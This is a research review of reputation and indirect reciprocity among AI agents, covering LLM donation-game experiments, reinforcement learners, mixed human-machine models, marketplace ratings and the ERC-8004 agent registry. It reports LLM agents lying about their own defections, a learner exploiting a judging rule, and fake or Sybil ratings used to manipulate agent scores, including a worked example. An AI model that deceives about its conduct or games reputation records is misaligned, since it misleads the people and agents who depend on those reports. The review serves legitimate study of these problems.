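| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 81% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 99% | 20% |
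| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |

Allowing donors to describe their own conduct nearly destroyed cooperation in three of the eight models. Only 15% of Llama's self-reports were honest, 36% of Qwen3's and 49% of Kimi's. The lies hid defections poorly because recipients still posted their own accounts. One Qwen3 donor expected the recipient to contradict it, but defected and lied anyway, reasoning that conflicting reports would leave others uncertain in the first round. Payoffs in these groups were low because so few members helped.

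Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models when donors can lie. That is true compared with having no gossip, but the results for Llama and Qwen3 show that letting agents make additional claims can do much more harm than good. A registry that accepts an agent's own account of a disputed transaction would allow the same kind of claims.

The researchers also conclude that digits can't fully replace words, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the digits had an agreed meaning, four models did about as well as with words or slightly better, and the other four did worse. Each condition had only five runs, and none of those four drops is large compared with the variation between runs. Having an agreed meaning clearly mattered more than using words instead of digits. Without it, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 99% to 20%. Words may help mainly because models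 already treat praise as good and criticism as bad.

#### Helping when nothing comes back

GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time when it knew which round was the last, and 100% of the time when the discount factor was 0.1. In a related game where both partners choose at once, it cooperated 91% of the time even without gossip. These are mistakes by the standard that Zhu and colleagues set in the prompt, because the agent gives up *c* with no prospect of a return.

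The mistakes do no harm in a group of only GPT-4o mini agents, since all of them benefit, but they would matter in a mixed group. Suppose one agent that always defects joins eight GPT-4o mini agents in the game with a known last round, and the eight keep helping 96% of the time whatever the log contains. The defector would finish with about 19 points and the others with about 13 on average. Zhu and colleagues did not run this test, and criticism in the log might make the eight more careful.

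GPT-4o mini cooperated too much, but it didn't ignore reputation. In the donation game, it helped far more often with gossip than without it, so it responded to the possibility of being judged. However, it kept helping even when theory predicts that the benefits of a good reputation can't make up for what the donor gives away.

### Reputation when agents choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents can drop partners they distrust. RepuNet stores each agent's opinion of the others as a sentence and a score from −1 to 1. After an encounter, the language model updates the agent's opinion of its partner based on what just happened and the previous opinion. It then decides whether to keep the connection and whether to gossip about the partner. The researchers specified no assessment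 rule and let the model decide how to judge partners.

The experiments used groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some with prosocial preferences and some with self-interested ones. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested with partners who could betray them. The table gives average cooperation in the last five rounds, over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
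|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the effect came from stored reputations, and gossip added little. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so it probably gave agents few warnings about bad partners. The agents met the same partners repeatedly, so they were able to rely mainly on their own dealings with them. The results therefore combine direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and partner choice, and can't show how well reputation would work among strangers.

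RepuNet also lets agents avoid the problem of justified refusal. An agent that distrusts a partner can end the connection instead of meeting it and defecting, so its record shows no refusal for others to misjudge. Ren and colleagues found that cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left defectors isolated. Ending connections works only if agents can choose their partners, and an agent that others drop by mistake may get few chances to recover.

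### Reputation compared with contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* matched six newer models against one another in every combination, a setup closer to an open network than a group of identical agents would be. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all six consistently defected in one-off games. It then compared reputation with three alternatives: repeated play with the same partner, a trusted mediator that can act for the players, and contracts that transfer payments based on each player's actions.

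Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Both can change what an agent gains from a single encounter, so they don't depend on another agent later judging a refusal correctly. Reputation is more useful where agents cannot enforce a contract or agree on a mediator.

*CoopEval* also simulated populations in which payoffs alone determined which models became more common, and cooperation increased under the mechanisms. Vallinder and Hughes found that GPT-4o agents instead became less generous over the generations. Selection apparently favours cooperation only if the group's members already reward it enough that generous agents earn more.

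### Small groups, few runs and stated goals

Each agent in Zhu and colleagues' donation game makes only four choices as a donor. A run contains 36 choices, and five runs give 180 for each model and condition. The runs are too short to show whether disagreements build up, as they do under Stern Judging when opinions are private, so a rule that would fail in a long-running network could appear to work well in the experiment.

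Small changes in the set-up also had large and inconsistent effects. When Zhu and colleagues removed the step in which agents reflect on past rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rose from 60% to 98%, while Qwen3's fell from 69% to zero. With gossip in both games, Llama 4 Maverick helped 94% of the time in the donation game but only 17% of the time in the game where both partners choose at once. How models rank in one such game is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in another.

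The prompts also left the agents less to work out for themselves. Zhu and colleagues gave each agent the payoffs and the discount factor, told it that messages could affect how others treat the donor, and asked it whether deviating would raise its total payoff. In the main tests they also explained how to check for an equilibrium, though the strongest models cooperated just as much without this explanation. An agent that buys services for a company would have to infer most of this from a vaguer goal. It might not recognise that a refusal will affect its reputation, or that its operator would want it to care about that.

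## Studies of learning agents and of populations that mix people and machines

Unlike language models, which are trained on text about reputation, a reinforcement learning agent can start with no knowledge of it. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its final behaviour is therefore evidence of what an assessment rule rewards, including ways of exploiting the rule that a theorist may not have thought to test.

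In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a donation game with public reputation labels. The agents had to learn both how to treat each label and which acts deserved it. According to the summary in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, cooperation did not emerge from scratch, and the researchers proposed two remedies. One was to add "seed agents" with a fixed strategy. The other was an extra reward for how well an agent's strategy would do against a copy of itself. Against a copy, helping earns *b* − *c* and refusing earns nothing, so this reward largely removes the dilemma the agents were supposed to solve.

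### Tracing a reward through other agents' opinions

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "influence attribution problem". If A helps B, A loses *c* at once. B's rating of A affects whether C later helps A. C's choice then affects C's rating, which affects how others treat C. Standard learning methods use only A's actions and the rewards that follow, so A has to learn about this chain by trial and error.

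Lin and colleagues' learner calculates the chain instead. In their version of the game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then adds a rating between 0 and 1 to the donor's public record. The ratings mean nothing to the learner at first. One small neural network decides how much it gives, and another decides how it rates donors. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner plays against the other agents and records their gifts and ratings.
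2. It trains a model of each agent to imitate that agent's giving and rating.
3. It replays the encounters with these models in place of the real agents, calculates how small changes to its own networks would affect its total reward, and makes the changes that increase it.

The third step works because each gift and rating is a smooth function of earlier ones. In a three-encounter example with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the learner gives 0.50 to one agent, which rates it 0.39. A second agent reads that rating and gives the learner 0.56, and the learner then gives that agent 0.50. The learner's total is about 0.12. Changing its first gift would change its rating and therefore the gift it receives, and a single calculation covers all these effects. For one network weight, the calculation gave an effect of 0.0100 per unit of change, while changing the weight slightly and rerunning the game gave 0.0101.

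### The 99% result

The main test used *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, and the learner faced two agents with fixed behaviour. One, a defector, never gave anything. The other, a "hybrid cooperator", gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were higher. Both rated donors by Simple Standing. To do well, the learner had to help the cooperator, refuse the defector, and rate the cooperator highly enough to keep it giving.

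Lin and colleagues' benchmark for full cooperation was an average of 2.25 points per encounter. Over 20 runs, their learner averaged 2.225 points, or 99% of the benchmark, and in every run it learned to vary both its gifts and its ratings. Three standard methods, which estimate the value of each action from sampled rewards, reached 69% to 80% of the benchmark. In all ten runs of each method, both networks gave practically the same output whatever the input. The paper's main text describes these constant outputs as almost no giving, but its appendix describes them as almost unconditional giving. LR2, a method that adds a bonus for having a good reputation, also failed to learn a rule that depended on context.

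In this test, an agent that helped both opponents and always received help from the cooperator would average 2.00, or 89% of the benchmark, so learning to refuse the defector could add only the remaining 11%. Lin and colleagues introduced the hybrid cooperator because ordinary followers of Simple Standing or Stern Judging do not force a learner to vary both its gifts and its ratings. The 99% result therefore does not measure success against followers of either rule.

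### What the learner did towards bad recipients

The method requires smooth versions of the assessment rules. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how much a donor's new rating changes when the donor gives the full amount instead of nothing.

| Recipient's reputation | Simple Standing | Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.01 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | +0.12 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | +0.49 | 0 |
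| 0.7 | +0.87 | +0.75 |
| 1 | +0.98 | +0.97 |

A donor that helps a recipient with a very bad reputation gains almost nothing under Simple Standing and badly damages its own rating under Stern Judging. A learner that responds only to rewards should refuse such recipients under both rules, but whether it learned to do so depended on how many it met.

Lin and colleagues first trained only the giving network, against two followers of Stern Judging, with starting reputations spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the learner had access to its opponents' true rules, it learned in all five runs to give nearly everything to recipients with high reputations and almost nothing to those with low ones, and it earned 72% of the benchmark. When it had to build its own models of the opponents, it learned this in seven of ten runs and treated everyone alike in the other three.

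Succeeding in even seven runs out of ten required 100 practice games in which the learner gave random amounts. With the basic method, only one run in three succeeded. A learner that already cooperates collects little data on what happens when it refuses, so its models predict those outcomes unreliably. An agent trained mainly on records of successful cooperation could have the same gap.

In larger groups of 5 to 30 agents, the learner earned 93% to 95% of the benchmark by helping everyone, even though the others still used Stern Judging. It also helped everyone when its opponents followed Simple Standing. Bad recipients are scarce in such populations, so learning to refuse them gains the learner little. In the main test, where one of the two opponents was a defector, the learner did refuse recipients with low reputations under Simple Standing.

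Training among cooperators may therefore produce an agent that helps unconditionally, and such agents let defectors spread. Lin and colleagues did not add defectors after training, so they did not measure how much such an agent would lose before it adapted.

The learner also exploited Stern Judging. In a variant where both partners choose at once, each gets 3 points if both cooperate, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5. Against two followers of Stern Judging, the learner averaged 3.62 points a round. Only the 5-point outcome is worth more than 3, so the learner must have defected on cooperating partners in at least 31% of rounds. It defected while its reputation was still good, before the resulting bad ratings lowered it. The stability proofs assume that each new verdict replaces the last, so this result does not contradict them. Here ratings accumulate, and a good record can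 probably stay good despite some defections, as it could when observers kept finer scores.

### How the learner rated others

An agent gains nothing directly from rating another, so the learner's ratings show when informative reports are in an agent's own interest. In one test, the other agents rated donors by the amount they gave, and Lin and colleagues fixed the learner's gifts to match each recipient's reputation. The learner then gave everyone the highest rating. High ratings made it give more, which improved its own reputation and brought it more help.

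The learner rated more selectively when it faced a defector and a "proud cooperator", which gives generously only while its own reputation is high. With access to these agents' true rules, the learner gave higher ratings to donors that gave more, and reached up to 94% of the benchmark. High ratings kept the proud cooperator generous. Low ratings for the defector also benefited the learner, because it then stopped giving to the defector and, under Simple Standing, the refusals did not hurt its reputation. An agent that can lower a recipient's reputation can therefore create its own excuse for refusing to help. The defector deserved its low ratings, but the incentive would exist even if it did not.

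These benefits depended on meeting the same agents again. When Lin and colleagues repeated the main test with each donor giving to each recipient only once per game, the learner's payoff fell from 98% of the benchmark to 80%. The learner still varied its gifts in six of seven runs, but its ratings became constant in all seven. The training signal for ratings had become five times weaker.

The learner had almost no incentive left to rate the cooperator accurately, because it gave its rating only after receiving the cooperator's gift, and no second gift followed under this schedule. Similarly, the recipients' reports in Zhu and colleagues' proof did not affect their own payoffs. Among strangers, self-interest alone gives an agent little reason to rate others accurately, even if accurate ratings would benefit the whole population.

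A single rating also matters less in a larger group. In a harder version with *c* = 5 and about equal numbers of proud cooperators and defectors, the learner averaged 1.20 points per encounter among three agents but 0.58 to 0.96 in groups of 5 to 30, where each proud cooperator's reputation depended mostly on other agents' ratings.

### When every agent learns

The other agents' rules stayed fixed in all of these experiments, so the results show which response to a rule is profitable, but not whether the rule would survive if everyone learned. Followers of Stern Judging might find a defence against the learner that exploited them, or stop checking reputations because nearly everyone was good. Lin and colleagues limit their claims to a single learner facing a fixed population and a public record.

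*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* let 100 agents learn at the same time. Each agent estimated the long-run value of helping and refusing for every combination of its own reputation and its partner's, and usually chose the action with the higher estimate. The paper proves that a set of strategies is stable under this kind of learning if every prescribed action is strictly the best response to what the others do. Further learning then corrects small errors in the estimates.

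The simulation of Image Scoring easily met the condition for cooperation, γ*q* > *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight on future payoffs and *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, γ has to be above about 0.22, and the agents had a γ of 0.999.

The agents began with estimates that favoured refusing everyone and learned to help good partners. However, the simulation did not test agents that care only moderately about the future. The researchers also made the agents refuse all bad partners, which removed the choice that makes Image Scoring unstable.

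The leading eight do not need this restriction. In further simulations, populations that began as defectors could reach each of the eight strategies when everyone judged by the matching assessment rule. Universal defection can be stable for learners too, and the paper attributes their escape from it to chance variation in the encounters they learn from. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of encounters in each update, so learners that average over four times as many encounters see half the variation and may remain defectors for longer. The researchers chose the assessment rule and the agents learned only how to act, so the results do not show which rule self-interested learners would adopt.

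### A few fixed agents among adaptive people

*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) also models seed agents. Its population is like the one in the simulations of language models' verdicts, with 100 members and a shared reputation record. Most members represent people, who can change strategy by copying others, and the rest are artificial agents that never change theirs. Each type of error occurs 1% of the time, and *b* is only twice *c*, a ratio too low for cooperation to become established among the people alone.

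The table shows the results when the artificial agents were discriminators. In two of the three versions, people regarded the machines as always good or always bad, whatever the machines did.

| Assessment rule | Machines judged like everyone else | Machines always regarded as good | Machines always regarded as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Cooperation rises, then falls slightly as more are added | Larger rise | A few help; many do harm |
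| Simple Standing | Nearly everyone cooperates with about 5 machines in 100 | Similar | A few help; many do harm |
| Stern Judging | Nearly everyone cooperates with about 5 machines in 100 | Similar | A few help; many do harm |
| Shunning | Little effect | High cooperation | No clear gain |

When *b* was only 1.1 times *c*, Simple Standing and Stern Judging needed about 15 machines in 100. The paper prints these shares as 0.05% and 0.15%, but they must be the fractions 0.05 and 0.15, because either percentage of a population of 100 would be less than one machine.

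Shunning benefited from machines with a permanently good reputation because discriminators could reliably find a good recipient to help and so recover their own reputations. Machines with a permanently bad reputation still refused to help defectors, which made others more likely to copy discriminators. In large numbers, though, these machines also refused to help one another, which lowered cooperation.

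Five machines cannot make discrimination profitable by themselves. If a population contains only discriminators and defectors and there are no errors, a short calculation shows that discriminators earn more under Simple Standing or Stern Judging only if their share is above *c*/*b*. That is half the population when *b* = 2*c*, and 91% when *b* = 1.1*c*. Much of the machines' influence comes from the fact that some people copy them, since people sometimes copy a member that earns less than they do, while the machines never copy anyone. When Pires and Santos ran the model without letting people copy machines, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so the change in payoffs also contributes. How far the result applies to real people therefore depends partly on whether they would imitate how a machine treats others.

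Defectors exploited machines that always helped, and these machines hardly changed cooperation among the adaptive members. Machines that always refused destroyed cooperation under every assessment rule, even when they were a small share of the population and the benefit of helping was high. An operator that deploys a few such machines could therefore do more damage than the same number of unconditional helpers could repair.

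*The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) extends the model to private opinions. Without gossip, people in the model regard defectors almost as favourably as discriminators and unconditional helpers, so discriminators punish defectors ineffectively. Adding a discriminating machine widens the gap between defectors' reputations and those of the other two groups. The model assumes that the machine interacts with more people than any person does, which gives observers more chances to see how others behave towards it, and that people judge it by a different rule from the one they use for one another. The second assumption draws on evidence that people judge machines mainly by their actions and other people by their intentions. The people in both models are simulated, and Pires was still developing studies with human participants of which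 rules people apply to machines.

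## Rating records in working marketplaces and agent registries

In the models, C judges A by how A treated B, but in most working rating systems B rates A. The table compares three systems. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) studied the online marketplace eBay. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied several marketplaces, mainly a large one where employers hire people for remote work. The third system is ERC-8004, a standard for registries of AI agents on Ethereum and other blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured its use on three chains.

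| System | Who rates whom | What the record contains | Does the score depend on the other party's reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's original ratings | Buyer and seller rate each other | Positive, neutral or negative, with a comment | No |
| eBay's detailed seller ratings, from 2007 | Buyer rates seller | One to five points on four questions; only averages are public | No |
| Online labour market | Employer and worker rate each other | One to five points on six aspects, with a comment | No, but larger projects count for more |
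| ERC-8004 as deployed | Any account rates an agent, except the agent's owner or operator | Any number, two optional labels and an optional link to evidence | No, but readers can choose which raters to include |

Good service raises a supplier's score and bad service lowers it, whoever the customer was. These are first-order rules, closest to Image Scoring.

### Retaliation on eBay

When Bolton and colleagues collected their data in 2006 and 2007, eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could respond to a bad rating by giving the buyer one. The timing suggests that many did. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers' negative ratings came a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

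Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases where both sides left ratings, but the threat of it probably kept many unhappy buyers quiet. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, although Dellarocas and Wood had earlier estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

In spring 2007, eBay added detailed ratings alongside its original ones. Only buyers could give them, and sellers saw only their averages, once they had received at least ten. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating still gave a positive original rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those who also gave a negative original rating. The original ratings barely changed, so the benefit came from giving buyers a second, safer way to complain.

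Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 192 participants. Adding one-sided ratings increased the gains from trade by 27%. A design in which neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own increased them by 16%, but this increase could have been chance. Under that design, the share of sellers who left ratings fell from about 60% to 34%.

Sellers who retaliate against buyers suppress reports of bad conduct. All four assessment rules depend on those reports, so agents would face this problem whichever rule they used, even though a retaliating seller isn't judging how the buyer treated anyone else.

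### Why ratings drift upwards

The labour market already prevented direct retaliation. Employers and workers had 14 days to rate each other, and neither saw the other's rating before giving their own. Even so, Filippas and colleagues found that workers' average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%.

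Filippas and colleagues attribute more than half of the six-year increase in ratings to falling standards, though some of the work may also have improved. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The platform also collected private ratings for a time. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% publicly gave that worker at least four stars.

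After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that usually hid which employer had given which rating. The private ratings then started to rise too. Workers could rarely identify who had criticized them, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers raised their ratings because they were reluctant to damage workers' prospects. As high ratings become normal, a mildly critical rating does more damage, so raters become even more reluctant to give one.

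Inflated ratings can still be informative if there are enough of them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to predict a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Few AI agents have a record that long. In Xiong and colleagues' data, rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base.

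### ERC-8004 and who may rate an agent

ERC-8004 gives each agent an identity on a blockchain and stores ratings of the agent. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three chains by May 2026.

The rule on who may rate an agent changed between the drafts and the launch. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed that an agent authorise a client to rate it when it accepts the client's task, so a client whose task was declined could not leave a rating. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and set a rating scale from 0 to 100. It acknowledged that authorisation only partly prevents abuse, because fake clients can still inflate an agent's reputation.

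The version that went live in January 2026 has no such requirement. According to QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), anyone with an Ethereum wallet can submit a rating, except the agent's owner or an approved operator. eBay, by contrast, originally let members rate anyone, but from 1999 or 2000 it let them rate only people they had traded with.

The deployed registry also has no fixed scale. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests labels for quality, uptime, response time, revenue and trading returns, among others, but none for how an agent treats third parties. Developers can invent their own labels, but nothing ensures that two raters use the same label to mean the same thing. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of whichever ratings the reader selects.

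### False ratings and new identities

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
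| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers looked for coordinated raters by tracing which account first sent money to each rater and grouping those with the same source. A shared source doesn't prove common control, since unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same service. But the largest groups also rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

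A rating without evidence isn't necessarily false, because the evidence field is optional. The researchers therefore checked whether raters on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents use for payments, and only 6.2% had. Some ratings describe no service. In QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), an agent received 80 points with a comment that praised the standardisation of agent interactions but mentioned no job.

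Among agents that had both ratings flagged as coordinated and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Manipulating ratings costs little compared with even the small sums that agents earn. For labels that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, a single extra rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90. On Base, that rating would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

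Ratings remained concentrated later in the year. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page of live counts from an analytics site, covered 911,582 ratings at the start of December 2026. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater.

Agents can also escape a bad record by changing identity, which would let a cheat keep collecting any help meant for newcomers. On Ethereum, a single transaction registered as many as 182 agents. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so a cheat could buy one with a good record. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* notes that ERC-8004 does not link an agent's identities on different chains, and proposes linking them so that a penalty would stay with the agent even if it dropped the penalized identity. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting trust by network position, so that creating more fake identities in one part of the network would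 not increase the total trust that honest agents extend to that part.

### Rating a service and judging conduct

A service rating records how well A served B, usually in B's opinion. An assessment rule also covers whether A chose to help B at all. If only completed transactions can be rated, a refusal leaves no record, whether B was honest or a cheat.

Ratings in markets can often work without that record. A supplier that declines a paying customer loses the sale, whereas a donor who refuses saves *c*. Buyers can also avoid a bad seller without harming their own reputations, because nobody rates them for shopping elsewhere. The problem of excusing justified refusals therefore mostly disappears, and the success of ratings in markets is weak evidence for any of the four rules.

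The theory applies more directly when agents share data, warn one another or do unpaid favours, because refusing then saves the agent something. It also matters when a refusal enters the record indirectly. For example, SATI's guide defines success rate as the fraction of requests that succeed, so an agent that refuses to deal with cheats will look unreliable if a monitor counts declined requests as failures.

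eBay had one exception that resembled excusing a justified refusal. It could remove a rating if the buyer had not paid. However, this depended on what the buyer did in that sale, not on the buyer's reputation.

### A declined job and a bad rating

Suppose agent A has nine ratings of 95, all from clients whose own scores are 95. Agent B, a known cheat with a score of 20, offers A a job. A declines, and B gives A a rating of 0. The deployed registry allows this rating, but the two drafts of ERC-8004 would have prevented it because A never accepted the task.

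The table compares a plain average with an average that weights each rating by the rater's own score. B's rating has a weight of 0.20, and the nine other clients' ratings each have a weight of 0.95. Raters without a score have a weight of 0.50. The weighting is an illustration and not part of ERC-8004.

| Who gives A a rating of 0 | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95.0 | 95.0 |
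| B, under its own identity | 85.5 | 92.8 |
| B, through one new account | 85.5 | 89.8 |
| B, through five new accounts | 61.1 | 73.5 |

If other agents hire only suppliers that score at least 90, B's rating makes A ineligible under the plain average but not under the weighted one. But B can get around the weighting by opening a new account, because an unknown rater gets more weight than a known cheat. Five ratings on Base would cost about 1.4 cents at the median fee. Giving new accounts no weight would stop this, but it would also discount ratings from honest new clients.

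B could lower A's score even more if a reader accepts values outside the usual scale. A single rating of −855 would bring A's plain average down to zero. QuickNode's explorer excludes values below 0 or above 100 when it calculates scores.

Ignoring every rating from clients with bad reputations would work much like Staying, the rule under which a donor's reputation doesn't change when it deals with a bad recipient. If client B had a bad reputation, its rating could not lower agent A's score, whether A declined B's job or took B's money and delivered nothing. Distinguishing the two cases would require evidence of whether A accepted the job.

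Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence, for instance a settled payment. B never paid A, so under this rule it could not rate A under any identity, and A's score would stay at 95 without anyone having to assess B. Accomplices could still pay one another for sham jobs and leave good ratings. Xiong and colleagues also recommend using a median or trimmed average. The median in this example stays at 95 in every row, but a median does not protect an agent with only one rater.

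Existing systems that discount raters use simpler criteria than the one in the example. QuickNode's explorer gives less weight to wallets with little history, and eBay's Chinese site did not count ratings from buyers who had not verified their identity. Neither criterion depends on how the rater treats others. To apply the weighting in the example, a registry would need ratings of the raters, but ERC-8004 stores ratings only of registered agents. An agent can also rate others from an account that nobody can link to it.

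Data on agents judging other agents are scarce too. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined Ethereum records up to 9 June 2026 and found that agents rarely rated one another and that about 95% of registered agents had no clients on record. Because so few ratings include evidence of a job, the registry does not show how many ratings followed a refusal, or whether any of those refusals were justified.
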